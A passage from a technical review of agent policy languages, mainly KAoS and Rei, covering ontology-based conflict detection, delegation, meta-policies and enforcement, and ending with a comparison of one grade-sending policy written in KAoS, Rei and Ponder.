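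The policies use different terms, one referring to encrypted messages and the other to messages in general. Because the ontology defines encrypted messages as a subclass of messages, the reasoner can connect the policies without further information.

KAoS treats two classes as overlapping unless the reasoner can prove them disjoint. A fact missing from the ontology therefore makes KAoS report a false conflict rather than miss a real one. For example, a permission to send encrypted messages appears to conflict with a ban on sending unencrypted ones until someone states in the ontology that no message is both encrypted and unencrypted.

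### The trap in "only"

Restrictions with ∀ ("only") can cause a false alarm that is harder to explain. Suppose one policy permits members of the headquarters to use a radio channel and another forbids members of the navy to use it. The ontology states that nobody belongs to both groups, with ⊥ standing for the empty class:

```
UseByHQ    ≡ ChannelUse ⊓ ∀performedBy.HQMember
UseByNavy  ≡ ChannelUse ⊓ ∀performedBy.NavyMember
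HQMember ⊓ NavyMember ⊑ ⊥
```

The two action classes look disjoint, but they still overlap. A use of the channel that nobody performs belongs to both, just as a ward entry that nobody approved belongs to ∀approvedBy.Nurse. No such event can happen, but the reasoner has no way of knowing that. The ontology needs one more line:

```
Action ⊑ ∃performedBy.Actor
```

Every action now has at least one performer. An action in both classes would need a performer who belongs to both the headquarters and the navy, which is impossible, so the reasoner can prove the classes disjoint. This line belongs in the shared ontology of actions, where it is available to every policy.

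Writing both policies with ∃ instead of ∀ would not solve the problem, because two people, one from each group, might perform the same action together, and that action would belong to both classes. To rule this out, the ontology would have to state that an action has at most one performer.

The choice between ∀ and ∃ matters more for recipients, because a message often has several. Both printed versions of the Arabello ban cover a message only if *all* its recipients are outsiders. An officer could therefore send an unencrypted message to an outsider without violating the ban by copying in a colleague, unless the platform treats each copy as a separate message. A prohibition of this kind should use ∃, so that one outsider is enough to trigger it, and the matching permission should use ∀, so that it covers a message only if every recipient qualifies. The 2008 version of KAoS's policy editor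 lets policy authors choose between "all" and "some", but they must work out for themselves which one a given policy needs.

### Which policy prevails

In 2003, KAoS ranked policies by a number and by the time of their last update, with higher numbers and newer policies prevailing. A policy without a number could inherit one from its author or its action class. By 2008 the developers had found that people struggled to choose meaningful numbers and to keep track of how they related to each other. They were adding other criteria: the author's role, the policy's age, how broad a group of actors or actions it covers, whether it permits or forbids, and named levels such as high, medium and low. An administrator could also move a policy up or down the ranking by hand.

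These criteria can conflict. Uszok and colleagues give one example in which a larger domain's policies prevail over those of a domain inside it, and another in which policies for one model of robot prevail over policies for robots in general. The broader policy prevails in the first example and the narrower in the second, so an administrator has to decide which suits the organisation.

Donnelly and colleagues describe a case where the narrower policy should prevail. A coalition lets its officers read military reports but not satellite imagery, except imagery of an officer's own area of responsibility. Three policies produce this result if narrower policies take precedence, but if prohibitions always take precedence, officers can't see imagery even of their own areas. An ordinary file system would need separate rules for each group of officers and each folder, and perhaps a document explaining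 why the rules exist.

In 2003, KAoS also used precedence to rewrite policies. When two policies conflicted, an algorithm cut the overlap out of the lower-ranking one and left the rest of it in force. The developers call this *harmonisation*. They treat each policy as a set of combinations, one for every way of choosing a value from each of its ranges. If the lower-ranking policy L has the ranges L₁ to Lₙ and the higher-ranking policy H has the ranges H₁ to Hₙ, the k-th replacement policy is:

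```
(L₁ ∩ H₁) × ... × (Lₖ₋₁ ∩ Hₖ₋₁) × (Lₖ \ Hₖ) × Lₖ₊₁ × ... × Lₙ
```

The symbol ∩ keeps what two ranges share, and \ removes the second range from the first. For example, take a permission that lets ten agents send two kinds of message, reports and orders, to six destinations. It covers 10 × 2 × 6 = 120 combinations. A higher-ranking ban stops three of those agents from sending orders to two of the destinations, which removes 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 combinations. The algorithm replaces the permission with three new ones:

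| New permission | Agents | Messages | Destinations | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 7 outside the ban | Reports and orders | All 6 | 84 |
| 2 | The 3 under the ban | Reports | All 6 | 18 |
| 3 | The 3 under the ban | Orders | The 4 outside the ban | 12 |

Together these cover 114 combinations (120 minus 6), and none appears twice. If the ban applied to all ten agents, the first row would be empty and KAoS would drop it. If the ban covered the whole permission, nothing would remain. The replacements keep the priority and date of the original permission, and KAoS stores a pointer to the original so that it can be restored if an administrator later deletes the ban.

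Harmonisation resolves the conflict in advance, but it replaces a policy that an administrator wrote with several automatically generated ones. The 2008 version leaves overlapping policies unchanged if their ranks differ, because the higher-ranked one will prevail when a case arises. If their ranks are equal, it rejects the new policy and recommends changes.

When no policy covers an action, KAoS applies a default that administrators set for each *domain*, a group of people and agents such as an office, a whole organisation or a temporary team. A "tyrannical" domain forbids whatever no policy permits, and a "laissez-faire" domain permits whatever no policy forbids. If an agent belongs to several domains with different defaults, the 2003 version applies the default of the domain with the highest priority.

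### From enforcer to decision

Suppose the administrators settle the conflict over Gao by raising the ban to priority 8. An agent at the headquarters then tries to send an encrypted order to an agent in Gao.

1. An *enforcer*, a component written for that particular messaging platform, intercepts the message before it leaves.
2. The enforcer describes the attempted action in the vocabulary of the ontology. The description includes the sender's identifier, the class of action and properties such as the destination.
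3. The enforcer passes this description to the *guard*, which serves as the policy decision point.
4. The guard goes through its policies from the highest rank down and compares each property of the action with the range in the policy's action class. The ban on messages to Gao comes first and matches, so it prevails over the permission.
5. The guard returns a refusal that identifies the ban as the reason, although a secure application may withhold that information. The enforcer blocks the message.

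If the guard had found no matching policy, it would have applied the domain's default. If it had permitted the message, it would also have listed any obligations the message triggered, in order of importance. For example, a policy might require the sender to log every secret message.

When programmers move KAoS to a new robot or network, the only part they have to write is the enforcer, the code that intercepts actions and blocks them. A registry lists the available enforcers. The 2003 policy editor offers authors only the actions that have an enforcer in the registry, so nobody can issue a policy that the system cannot enforce.

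An enforcer cannot always describe an action completely, so in 2003 Uszok and colleagues adopted a cautious rule for missing values. A missing value is treated as matching a prohibition but not a permission, so it always counts against the action. This closes the gap that an open-world reasoner leaves in the hospital example. If the robot's entry has no approval on record, the guard refuses it whether the hospital wrote its rule as a permission for approved entries or as a ban on unapproved ones. If a patient's test result is missing, a ban on entering the rooms of infectious patients also keeps the robot out. An enforcer that supplies poor descriptions will therefore block many harmless actions, and the developers left open whether the rule would suit every application.

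How firmly a policy binds an agent depends on where the enforcer runs. Enforcers built into the operating system or virtual machine are the strongest, since they govern any program that runs there, however its author wrote it. Aroma, one virtual machine that KAoS used, can limit how much processor time, disk space and network capacity a program consumes. Other enforcers are part of an agent platform and control only agents that use a modified registration component. Agents that do not use it typically receive very limited permissions, which gives their authors a reason to adopt it.

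A policy can also specify whether it is enforced at the actor's end or the target's. The Arabello ban specifies the actor's end, because the headquarters does not control the machines of the outsiders who receive its messages. Ponder needed a separate policy type, `refrain`, for bans enforced at the actor's end.

KAoS, like Rei, needs a monitor for obligations. If a policy requires an agent to report its status every five minutes, the monitor must detect a missing report. It can then try to fix the fault, reduce the agent's permissions or report the failure to a service that tracks agents' reputations. The 2003 version could represent obligations and check them for conflicts but could not enforce them. By 2008, developers could add a monitor that tracks whether agents fulfil their obligations and notifies whoever is responsible, and another component that passes an obligation to a different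 agent.

### Compiling policies into lookup tables

OWL reasoning is slow compared with the speed at which agents act. KAoS therefore does most of it in advance, when an administrator adds or changes a policy. Its Distributed Directory Service runs the reasoner and converts each OWL policy into a structure like a hash table, a form of storage that lets a program find an entry without searching the whole collection. In outline, the entry for a ban on publishing weather reports might look like this:

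```
policy 31: forbid, priority 8
  action       publish
  content      {weather report, storm warning, ...}
  performedBy  {agent7, agent12, agent40}
```

The controlled program may have only a general `publish` operation, with a parameter for the content, and no specific operation for publishing weather reports. In that case, the conversion names the general operation and restricts the parameter. The reasoner has already established that a storm warning is a kind of weather report and that three particular agents belong to the class the policy mentions, so the guard only has to look up the values.

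Such a table becomes out of date when the world changes. For example, if a new agent joins the class, the list of performers in policy 31 is wrong. The directory service records what it has sent to each guard, so when agents register or leave, it can work out which guards need an update.

Guards can also save their tables and restart from them without connecting to the directory, so policies can govern a sensor that operates alone. Uszok and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the worst outcome of a failed connection was a temporary failure to notify enforcers of relevant changes. That can be serious, because if an administrator withdraws an agent's rights during the interruption, the agent keeps them wherever enforcers have not been notified.

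*KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes a version of KAoS with a similar delay, built for Globus, a system for sharing computers between institutions. This version gave each permitted client a short-lived certificate and could not revoke it, so a new policy took effect only when the old certificate expired.

### How fast it runs

The developers ran their first performance tests in 2003, on a 1.2 GHz Pentium III computer with 640 MB of memory. KAoS took a fraction of a second to detect and resolve conflicts when an administrator added a policy. Entering the policy in the theorem prover's database typically took about ten times as long, for reasons the developers did not yet fully understand.

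In 2004, Uszok and colleagues reported that an enforcer received an answer to its query in less than a millisecond on average. They also tested KAoS in UltraLog, a DARPA programme on military logistics software that had to survive attacks and failures. Performance was acceptable with more than a thousand agents, a dozen or more platforms and hundreds of policies, and the system could check and distribute a policy change in a few seconds. The 2008 figure for a guard's check is "a few milliseconds", but neither report gives enough detail about the hardware or the policies to tell whether KAoS had become slower.

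These numbers suggest that ontology-based policies need not slow agents down much if the system does the time-consuming reasoning beforehand. But they all come from the developers, and an average can hide occasional long delays that would matter to a moving robot.

The fullest test of KAoS with robots took place outdoors, on a Navy pier. Two people and five robots, in mixed teams communicating over ordinary Wi-Fi, searched the pier for an intruder and apprehended him. KAoS policies coordinated the teams in real time. In their summary of the exercise, Uszok and colleagues do not compare these teams with teams working without policies, so the exercise shows that KAoS can run in the field, but not that its policies improve teamwork.

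### "Only its own team"

Human–robot teamwork also calls for a kind of policy that OWL cannot express. One of the examples from 2008 is that a robot may request help only from current members of its own team. A description logic class can restrict the robot that asks and, separately, the robot that it asks, but it cannot require that both have the same team. The policy compares two chains of properties that start from the same request:

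```
request → performedBy    → team
request → hasDestination → team
```

Such a comparison needs a role-value map, which OWL-DL, the version of OWL that KAoS used, does not provide. With only two teams, a policy writer could avoid the role-value map by defining one class of requests within team A and another within team B, and permitting both. That approach fails when teams form and dissolve during an operation. Uszok and colleagues had the same problem with a policy under which the results of a calculation go only to the parties who supplied the data. The imagery policy of Donnelly and colleagues also requires comparing two values, the area in a report and the area of the officer who asks for it.

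KAoS adds role-value maps in a separate step. It first tests whether an action satisfies the OWL part of the class, and only then compares the values at the ends of the two chains. By 2008 a policy author could require that the two sets of values be equal, that one contain the other, that they share at least one value, or that they share none. An organisation can therefore forbid employees to use other departments' printers, or let users share documents only if they hold a credential in common.

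The comparison is easy for a particular request because the robots and their teams are known. Comparing two policies is harder because the reasoner has to consider every possible request. Suppose one policy permits requests to the robot's own team and another forbids requests to other teams. Without the role-value maps, both policies cover any request from one robot to another, so the reasoner finds an overlap, even though no request to a single robot on a single team could fall under both. As Uszok and colleagues explain, the policy manager then has to determine whether the maps rule out the overlap.

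Ignoring the maps is fairly safe when searching for conflicts because it only makes the classes larger, which leads to false alarms. It would be dangerous when checking whether a planned action is permitted, because the reasoner might find that "ask a robot for help" falls entirely within the permission even though the robot could belong to another team.

### Checking a rescue plan

A guard rules on an action when an agent attempts it, but an agent that plans ahead is better off learning earlier that a step is forbidden. The IHMC group and the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute in Edinburgh built a demonstration of such advance checks. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues describe the scenario in *Applying KAoS Services to Ensure Policy Compliance for Semantic Web Services*. An airman has come down in the Red Sea between four fictional countries, with Arabello to the east and Agadez,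 Binni and Gao to the west. Sensors in his suit report his injuries. A US helicopter on a ship, a Gaoan helicopter based in Binni and an Arabello patrol boat could all reach him, but coalition policy forbids members to transport injured airmen in Gaoan helicopters.

Edinburgh's planning software, I-X, chooses a template for the rescue and looks for services to fill it in. If the airman has serious burns, it first searches a directory of services for a hospital that can treat them. It finds one in Arabello, then searches for rescuers who can pick him up from the sea and take him there. I-X then sends the plan to KAoS.

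A step in a plan is not yet a particular event, because details such as the exact time or crew may still be open. KAoS therefore represents it as a class of possible actions and uses subsumption to compare that class with those of the policies. There are three possible results:

- The step's class lies entirely within the classes of permitted actions, so KAoS authorizes the step. Several permissions can cover it jointly even if none does so alone.
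- The step's class lies entirely within the classes of forbidden actions, so KAoS rejects the step.
- The step's class lies partly inside a policy's class and partly outside it, so KAoS can conclude only that the step might be allowed.

The step "A helicopter from the region takes the airman to hospital" would give the third result, since the helicopter might be Gaoan. KAoS can then subtract the forbidden part from the step, using the same algorithm as in harmonisation, which leaves transport by any non-Gaoan helicopter. In 2004 the developers were still working out a general way to translate that remainder back into the planner's language.

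KAoS also checks whether the plan would trigger any obligations. In the demonstration, it finds a policy that requires someone to notify the coalition commander once the airman is safe. KAoS then inserts a step that calls a notification service and returns the amended plan to I-X. The planner therefore does not need to be given every policy in advance.

Checks continue while the rescuers carry out the plan, because some facts are not available earlier and a faulty or malicious program might depart from the plan. Enforcers also intercept the directory's replies and remove Gaoan helicopters from them. Uszok and colleagues note that coalition members may not want Gao to learn that a policy automatically discards its offers of help. KAoS keeps policies separate from the public descriptions of services, so the policy can stay secret, but this secrecy also means that Gao could not challenge it.

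In 2004 KAoS checked each step by itself, and its developers left taking the surrounding steps into account to future work. Two steps can each be permissible and still defeat a policy together. For example, an agent might copy a secret file to a shared folder and then give outsiders access to the folder. Unless some policy covers the combination, a check of individual steps will approve both.

### Later use

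KAoS later moved from agents into military communications. *Toward a Flexible Ontology-Based Policy Approach for Network Operations* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), written with US Army researchers, uses it to configure network equipment and radios. An application planning a transmission can send the guard a partial description and receive the maximum power and the range of frequencies the policies allow in that area. The developers also built a tool that converts existing descriptions of network devices into OWL with some human help, which reduces the work of building an ontology for each new network.

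The policy editor hides the ontology from most users. It presents a general sentence of the form "this actor is permitted to perform this action", and the user clicks on each part to choose something more specific from a menu. Uszok and colleagues argue that a policy's semantics are correct as long as the ontology is, because the menus come directly from the ontology and the translation into OWL is deterministic. That is true of the translation, but a user can still choose "all" where the policy needs "some", and the resulting OWL will contain the same mistake.

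By 2011, an overview of policy languages for the US Government's Digital Policy Management Standards Subgroup had named KAoS the "recommended policy ontology starting point". The developers of KAoS had also linked their ontology to UCore Semantic Layer, a general vocabulary that the US military had recently produced, so that KAoS could work with other military systems. Military vocabularies have continued to change. In 2024, the US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies chose the Basic Formal Ontology and its extension, the Common Core Ontology, as their baseline standards (Gambini 2024).

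## Rei: policies as logic rules

KAoS needed a separate step outside OWL to require that a robot ask only its own team for help. Rei's policies are Prolog rules, so the basic language can express such comparisons directly. Lalana Kagal developed Rei at HP Labs and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), for places where phones, handheld computers and printers find each other by short-range radio. Many of the people and devices in these places are strangers, so an administrator cannot list them in advance.

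Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2008), in *Security policies and trust in ubiquitous computing*, give the example of a natural disaster. Emergency medical technicians arrive from other regions and need patients' records, but no hospital could have known their names beforehand. A rule that gave access to anyone in the role of technician would let all of them read every resident's record. A better rule lets a technician read a patient's record only while treating that patient. This rule names nobody and relies on properties that the technician has to prove, for example with a certificate signed by a local authority, so it is only as reliable as the certificates.

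### Rules with variables

A *policy object* in Rei has the form `PolicyObject(Action, Conditions)`. It describes a right, prohibition, obligation or dispensation without specifying who holds it. A second construct, `has(Subject, PolicyObject)`, assigns it to someone. In slightly tidied notation, Kagal and colleagues write the rules about printers, badges and alimony as follows:

```
has(X, right(printAction1, employee(X, umbc)))
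has(X, prohibition(useFacultyPrinter, student(X, umbc)))
has(X, obligation(displayBadge, (employee(X, abc), atWork(X))))
has(john, dispensation(payAlimony, (wife(john, W), remarried(W))))
```

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, and a comma between conditions means "and". When Tim asks to print, the engine replaces X with `tim` in the first rule and tries to prove `employee(tim, umbc)`. If it succeeds, Tim has the right to print. Rei refuses any request that no rule covers, because an agent may perform an action only if it has a right to. Unlike Ponder, Rei needs no special construct for roles and groups, because membership is just another condition.

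A variable that appears twice must have the same value in both places. One of the paper's examples uses this to let Mark print as long as he works on the same project as John:

```
right(printLabPrinter, (project(john, P), project(mark, P)))
```

P can stand for any project, as long as both men are on it. The rule about robots and their teams would have the same form and would not need KAoS's extra step. But Rei, unlike description logics, does not guarantee an answer, because a Prolog program can run forever.

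Variables also make some mistakes easy. Kagal and colleagues print the badge rule with `Variable` as its subject but `X` in its conditions. In ordinary Prolog the two names would be unconnected, so everyone would have to display a badge whenever any employee of ABC was at work. *Rei* (Kagal 2002) describes an earlier version of the engine that avoided this with a separate declaration of which position in each condition stands for the agent.

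Rei can also describe an action by its name, targets, preconditions and effects. For example, printing a page requires a cartridge and paper and leaves one sheet fewer in the tray. Four operators combine simple actions into complex ones: do A and then B, do either A or B but not both, repeat A, and do A only once. A right to disinfect and then enter a ward therefore differs from two separate rights, which would let a robot enter without disinfecting first. A prohibition on a sequence could also block the two-step leak of a secret file that KAoS's step-by-step checks missed, but the 2003 engine supported these operators only for rights.

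### Excluding people nobody has on record

Kagal and colleagues give an example of a condition that admits members of the AI lab and anyone who is not a member of a group called IR. A semicolon means "or":

```
(labMember(X, ai) ; not(groupMember(X, ir)))
```

Suppose Omar belongs to IR, but the engine has no record of this. He is not in the AI lab, so the first half of the condition fails. The engine cannot prove that he belongs to IR, so the second half succeeds by negation as failure. A rule that granted a right on this condition would therefore grant it to Omar and to every stranger about whom the engine has no information, which is a serious weakness in a language designed for strangers.

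Rewriting the exclusion as a prohibition on members of IR would not help, because the engine still could not prove that Omar is a member. The author needs a condition that Omar must satisfy with evidence, such as a certificate of membership in an approved group.

Negation can also make the engine give inconsistent answers to two forms of the same question. If a query asks whether Omar may act, the engine finds no record that he is a member of IR, so the negation succeeds. But if the query asks *who* may act, ordinary Prolog tries `not(groupMember(X, ir))` before X has a value. The negation then fails if anyone is recorded as a member of IR, and the engine leaves Omar off the list.

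In 2002 Kagal defined `not` as true when a condition is false, but the 2003 paper defines it as true when the engine cannot prove the condition. Both versions ran on Prolog, so the later definition probably describes their behavior more accurately.

### Changing the rules by speaking

An administrator cannot write a complete policy if they cannot foresee every visitor. Rei therefore lets agents change one another's rights and obligations through *speech acts*, which are utterances that perform an act, such as promises and orders. Rei's four speech acts are delegate, request, revoke and cancel.

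| Speech act | Effect |
|---|---|
| Delegate a right | The receiver gains the right, provided the sender may delegate it and the receiver meets the conditions |
| Request an action | The receiver gains an obligation to perform the action, unless it refuses |
| Request a right | The receiver delegates the right to the sender, unless it refuses |
| Revoke a right | The receiver loses the right |
| Cancel a requested action | The receiver gains a dispensation from the obligation |
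| Cancel a requested right | The sender loses the right it had obtained |

Speech acts are actions, so policies govern them too. John might have the right to send Joan requests but not to delegate anything to her. Policies can also regulate whole conversations, for example by obliging an agent to answer any question it accepts. Kagal and Finin develop this use in *Modeling Conversation Policies using Permissions and Obligations*.

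An agent can always revoke a right that it delegated, but it needs a separate right to revoke anything else. In the 2002 version, revoking a right created a prohibition. If the domain also had a rule that rights prevail over prohibitions, a receiver that held the right on other grounds could keep it after the revocation. The Imperial group's software had the same problem.

The engine receives reports of speech acts only through its monitoring service, so if the report of a revocation is lost, the engine still treats the right as valid.

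### A chain of delegations

Rei distinguishes three rights for each action: the right to perform it, the right to let others perform it, and the right to let others delegate the right to perform it. Kagal and colleagues illustrate the third with a printer at UMBC. The chain below follows their example and adds a final recipient, Ravi.

1. John holds a right to let others delegate printing, and he passes it to Tim. Tim must belong to a research group, which is a condition of John's own right, and must be a UMBC employee, which John adds.
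2. Tim gives Jane the right to let others print. She must be a member of the AI lab and a UMBC employee, because of the conditions on John's right and on his delegation. Tim adds that she may delegate only in the morning.
3. Jane lets Ravi print. Ravi must belong to a research group, as Tim requires, and must also meet the conditions that John set for people further down the chain.

If anyone in the chain fails a condition on delegating, every delegation from that point on becomes invalid. These delegations do not give John, Tim or Jane the right to print. Jane cannot get that right by granting it to herself or to Tim, because the engine rejects circular delegations.

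Only the conditions limit the length of a delegation chain. Kagal and colleagues considered separating the right to pass on printing from the right to pass on delegation, but combined them because they expected conditions to keep delegation under control. If a policy writer forgets a condition, rights may therefore spread much further than intended. The paper also suggests a social check, in which the organisation can hold managers responsible for the conduct of anyone they delegate to.

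Suppose Jane leaves UMBC the week after she lets Ravi print. Under a *while-delegation*, which is Rei's default, her authority has to last as long as the right she granted, so Ravi can no longer print. Under a *when-delegation*, she only had to meet the conditions when she delegated, so Ravi keeps his right. A while-delegation is safer, but the engine has to recheck the delegation chain whenever Ravi asks to print. A when-delegation suits decisions that should stand after the person who made them leaves, such as a retired manager's approval of a long project.

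*The Why and How of Delegations in Distributed Security Systems*, which describes the same language, extends delegation from rights to obligations. John asks Marty to write a report, and Marty passes the task to Amy. *The Why and How of Delegations in Distributed Security Systems* defines three possible results:

- **Transfer.** Amy owes the report to John, and Marty has a dispensation.
- **Transformation.** Amy owes the report to Marty, who still owes it to John.
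- **Sharing.** Amy owes the report to John, and Marty must tell John that she has taken over.

By default Amy cannot refuse, although a designer can require Marty to ask her first. The choice among the three results determines whom John can hold accountable if the report never arrives. Under a transfer, Marty could get rid of every duty he is allowed to delegate, whereas a transformation leaves him answerable for Amy's work. At the time of the paper, the engine let agents delegate rights, but the developers were still adding support for delegating obligations.

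### Settling conflicts with meta-policies

When a right and a prohibition both apply to a request, the engine looks for a meta-policy, a rule about which should prevail. It does this only when the request arrives. Consider a federal inspector, Mary, who visits a hospital where these two rules are in force:

```
f1:  has(X, right(enterWard, inspector(X)))        // federal policy
s1:  has(X, prohibition(enterWard, visitor(X)))    // state policy
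```

Mary is both an inspector and a visitor, so she has a right to enter the ward and a prohibition against entering it. In the 2002 version, negative rules prevail by default, so the engine would refuse her entry.

The hospital can change that result by setting a *modality preference*, which determines whether positive or negative rules prevail for certain actions, for certain agents or for a whole policy. If it prefers positive rules for entering wards, Mary may go in. If it also prefers negative rules for visitors, the two preferences conflict. By default, a preference about actions outranks one about agents, and both outrank one about the whole policy, so Mary may still enter. A negative preference also makes dispensations prevail over obligations.

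The other kind of meta-policy sets *priorities*. The statement `overrides(federal, state)` gives every rule in the federal policy precedence over conflicting rules in the state policy, so f1 prevails and Mary may enter. An author can also rank individual rules. Adding `overrides(s1, f1)` would contradict the ranking of the policies, and the author would have to specify which ranking the engine should consult first. The default ordering covers only modality preferences, and Kagal and colleagues do not state whether a priority outranks a modality preference.

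Rei treats a clash between an obligation and a prohibition differently because, as in Ponder, an obligation does not include permission. A robot that must bring blood to Ward 3 still needs a right to enter. If another rule forbids entry, the engine compares the right with the prohibition and applies the meta-policies to decide whether the robot may enter. If the prohibition prevails, the robot keeps an obligation that it cannot lawfully fulfil, so a policy author would have to add a dispensation for such cases.

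Kagal and colleagues call the engine consistent and complete because it either allows or denies every request and never does both. These properties apply only to the engine's answers, which may still be wrong. The policy itself can contain many contradictions that its author discovers only when a request triggers one.

### Effects of meeting an obligation

In 2002 Kagal proposed that an obligation should list its consequences, and the 2003 version includes such lists. The hospital might write:

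```
has(robot, obligation(deliverBlood, emergencyCall(ward3),
      [priorityInLifts(robot)],          // if it delivers
      [suspendedFromDeliveries(robot)])) // if it does not
```

An emergency call from Ward 3 triggers the obligation. Rei provides the two lists but leaves the robot to decide how to compare them. The BOID architecture, by contrast, specifies how an agent weighs obligations against its desires.

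By 2008, Rei could also represent sanctions. Joshi and colleagues argue that people usually face more rules than they can satisfy at once, and that agents will too. They describe a medical record system that is allowed to share only limited information about a patient. When she needs emergency surgery, the surgical team asks for more, and the system has to weigh her privacy against the chance of saving her life. It might release the records once the team's software has agreed not to share them and to erase them afterwards. It might also work out the smallest amount of extra information the team needs.

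Joshi and colleagues also describe *conditional permissions*, which give an agent new duties when it uses a right. For example, a technician who refers a patient for further care must give the new carer access to the technician's notes. Because the duty arises only after the agent has used the permission, they suggest that whoever grants the permission should first consider how the agent has behaved before, or ask trusted devices nearby that have dealt with the agent.

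### From answers to enforcement

The Rei engine answers queries but does not enforce policies. `canPerformAction(tim, printAction1)` checks whether Tim may print, and replacing `tim` with a variable finds who may. `getObligations` lists an agent's current obligations. `doPerformAction` checks the right to perform an action and then records the action's effects as if it had taken place, but does not carry it out. Whatever controls the printer has to act on the engine's answer, as a KAoS enforcer acts on a guard's decision.

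Kagal and colleagues tested Rei in Vigil, a system that controls access to lamps, printers, fax machines and other services in a "smart space" such as an office. When a visitor's handheld requests the printer, a service manager consults a security agent, which reasons over a subset of Rei, and allows or refuses the request. A visitor without the necessary right can ask someone who has it for a delegation. Vigil gives delegated permissions a very short lifetime and checks the chain of delegations again when they expire, so if one person loses the right, everyone further down the chain soon loses it too. The same group built a hospital system in which a staff member's access to records depends on credentials, delegations and relationship to the patient.

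A later prototype moved enforcement onto the handheld. Patwardhan, Korolev and colleagues (2004) modified the operating system of Compaq and HP's iPaq pocket computers. Their paper, *Enforcing policies in Pervasive Environments*, describes a scenario in which Bob, a doctoral student, carries one into his own laboratory, lab A.

1. A beacon in the lab broadcasts a signed message at regular intervals. Bob's iPaq checks the signature and reads the address of the lab's policy server.
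2. The iPaq tells the server who is using it, where it is and what it can do.
3. The server asks the Rei engine which of those capabilities Bob may use. It lists the permitted ones in a signed certificate that expires after a set time.
4. The iPaq's operating system enforces the certificate. If Bob tries to use a forbidden function, the system blocks the attempt and displays an explanation.
5. If the iPaq hears no beacon for twice the usual interval, it returns to a restrictive default that allows little more than fetching a new certificate.

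Lab A lets Bob use every function of the device. He then walks into lab B, whose policy allows visitors to browse the web but not to use infrared or Bluetooth. A meta-policy can resolve the conflict by giving precedence to the policy of the lab where the device is, and ranking the university's policy above both.

With the certificate, the iPaq does not have to consult the engine for every action, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the arrangement. In a congested network, the iPaq may miss several beacon messages and suddenly shut off functions that Bob is entitled to use. The system also protects only against accidents and carelessness. It relies on the software on the device, so a user who tampers with that software can escape the policy. The paper presents a proof of concept and does not measure speed.

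### Later versions

Rei's first engine accepted policies in Prolog or in RDF Schema, a simple language for defining Web vocabularies. By 2004 Rei had a vocabulary in OWL-Lite, a restricted form of OWL, but kept Prolog-like variables for relations that OWL could not express. According to the project page, UMBC ebiquity's *Rei*, this version ran on XSB, another Prolog system, and included "what-if" analysis, which lets an author test how a policy change would affect particular cases. Such tests can expose a conflict in a case the author thinks to try, but they do not find every conflict in advance. Patwardhan and colleagues name finding conflicts in advance as an advantage of KAoS.

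Kagal later worked on privacy policies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Rei+* (Kagal, 2007) presents a successor to Rei written in N3, a compact notation for Semantic Web data, and motivates it with an example of information misuse. An unconscious man arrives at a hospital with drug-resistant tuberculosis. To trace his contacts, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) obtains his phone records from his telephone company, XPhone. When he later asks XPhone for a repair, an operator sees the CDC's request, guesses that he has a contagious disease, and refuses to send anyone.

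Ordinary access control would not prevent this, because the operator may have needed to see the file to do her job. Rei+ can restrict how people use data after they access it, as well as access itself. One of its examples encodes the part of the US Privacy Act that lets officials use records only for the purpose for which the government collected them. The rule compares that purpose with the official's responsibilities. It applies only to government employees, so XPhone would need its own similar rule to restrict the operator.

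Another example shows how a translation into logic can lose part of a policy. Under the English version of its policy, XPhone releases customers' information with their consent, when the law requires it, under valid legal process, or to protect health and safety. The N3 version covers legal requirements, subpoenas and customers' consent, but omits health and safety. Under the formal rule, XPhone could not give the CDC the unconscious man's records to protect other people.

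## One policy in three languages

Translating a policy into a formal language can drop part of it, as when XPhone's rule lost its clause on health and safety. Such losses are easier to spot when the same policy is written in several languages, as Tonti and colleagues did in 2003 with KAoS, Rei and Ponder. In their example, software agents act for professors and students at an academic institute. The policy allows a professor to send final examination grades to his or her own students, in encrypted form, and only after the institute's director has approved.

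### The three versions

The KAoS version consists of an action class and a permission for that class. In description logic, with shorter names, it looks like this:

```
GradeAction ≡ EncryptedCommunication
              ⊓ ∀performedBy.Professor
              ⊓ ∀hasDestination.Student
              ⊓ ∀hasApproval.Director

PositiveAuthorization(gradePolicy)
controls(gradePolicy, GradeAction)
siteOfEnforcement(gradePolicy, SubjectSite)
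priority(gradePolicy, 10)
```

The first line limits the class to encrypted communications. The next three lines require that all senders be professors, all recipients be students and all approvals come from the director. The remaining lines permit actions in the class, place enforcement at the professor's end and set a priority. The sign ≡ makes the conditions sufficient for membership in the class, so this policy does not have the fault in the first Arabello ban, though another KAoS example in the same paper does.

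The Rei version, with `S` for the student and `P` for the professor, describes the action and then grants a right to it:

```
action(sendGrades, [S, P], [], communicated(grade, S, P))

has(P, right(sendGrades,
    (action(sendGrades, [S, P], X, Y),
     professor(P), student(S, P),
     commType(encrypted), dataType(grade),
     approval(P, instituteDirector))))
```

The action involves a student and a professor, has no preconditions (the empty brackets) and results in the grade being communicated. A professor has the right to perform it if the engine can prove every condition in the list. The first condition connects `S` to the action, and `student(S, P)` requires `S` to be that professor's student. The last three conditions cover encryption, the type of data and the director's approval.

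In the Ponder version, with some names changed, `professors` and `students` stand for the domains that contain their agents:

```
inst auth+ sendGrades {
  subject  s = professors;
  target   channel = /services/CommunicationChannel;
  action   channel.communication("Encrypted", content, destination);
  when     content.getType = "Grade"
           && destination == (students -> select(x | x.professor == s))
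           && s.receivedApproval(s.getInstituteDirector()) == 'true';
}
```

This policy controls one method of one object, the institute's communication channel. The professor must call the method with "Encrypted" as its first argument. The `when` clause then checks that the content is a grade, that the destination matches the students whose professor is `s`, and that `s` has received the director's approval.

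### Where the versions differ

The three versions permit different messages if the published code is read literally. Tonti and colleagues do not discuss these differences. The table below covers encrypted messages from a professor to a single recipient.

| Message | KAoS | Rei | Ponder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade to the professor's own student, approved by the director | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
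| The same, with no approval from anyone | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| The same, approved by the director and also by a dean | Not permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Grade to another professor's student, approved by the director | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Something other than a grade, approved by the director | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |

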